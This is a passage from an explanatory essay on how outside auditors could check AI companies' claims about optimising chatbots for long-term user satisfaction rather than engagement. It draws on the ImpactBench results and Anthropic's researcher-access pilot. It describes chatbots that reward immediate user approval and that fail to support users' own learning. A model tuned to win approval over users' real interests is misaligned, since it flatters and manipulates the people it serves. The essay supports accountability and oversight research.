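*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes regular independent audits of AI advertising systems and strict separation between the teams that optimize ads and those that align the model. Separating the teams would help less if both had the same daily-user target, so an auditor would also need to see the company's internal goals. The public knows about the "Code Orange" memo only because employees described it to reporters.

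To check a promise about long-term satisfaction, an auditor would need the exact survey question, when the company asked it, whom it asked and how many answered, including people who had stopped using the chatbot. The auditor would also need results for every version the company tested, including those it rejected, to tell whether a bad result had ever blocked a release.

A signal's stated weight can also be a misleading measure of its influence. Suppose the reward gives long-term satisfaction a weight of 70% and immediate approval 30%, but predicted satisfaction varies little between answers, with a standard deviation of 0.1 against 0.5 for approval. The weighted standard deviations are then 0.07 and 0.15, so approval has about twice as much influence on which answer scores higher. The company could still truthfully say it weighted long-term satisfaction heavily. An auditor could test the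 claim by scoring pairs of answers with and without the satisfaction signal and counting how often the higher-scoring answer changed.

Outsiders can already test how chatbots behave. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and scored them on 809 measures related to human flourishing. The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They did especially badly at supporting users' own learning. Each model had only about six conversations per measure, which is too few to say much about a single measure. Outsiders also can't use the benchmark to learn what a company rewarded in training or what happened to real users.

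In spring 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford and Oxford, along with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers were free under their contracts to publish inconvenient findings, and Anthropic limited its review to privacy, confidential information, misuse and accuracy. The researchers saw only categories and percentages, so they couldn't read the conversations to check whether a badly worded question had put some in the wrong category.

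An audit of long-term satisfaction would need more than this pilot provided. The auditor would have to link the replies people received to their later answers, which means handling some of their most private records, but could do this on the company's own computers and take away only the totals. The company would also have to let the auditor inspect its reward weights and release decisions, neither of which the pilot covered.
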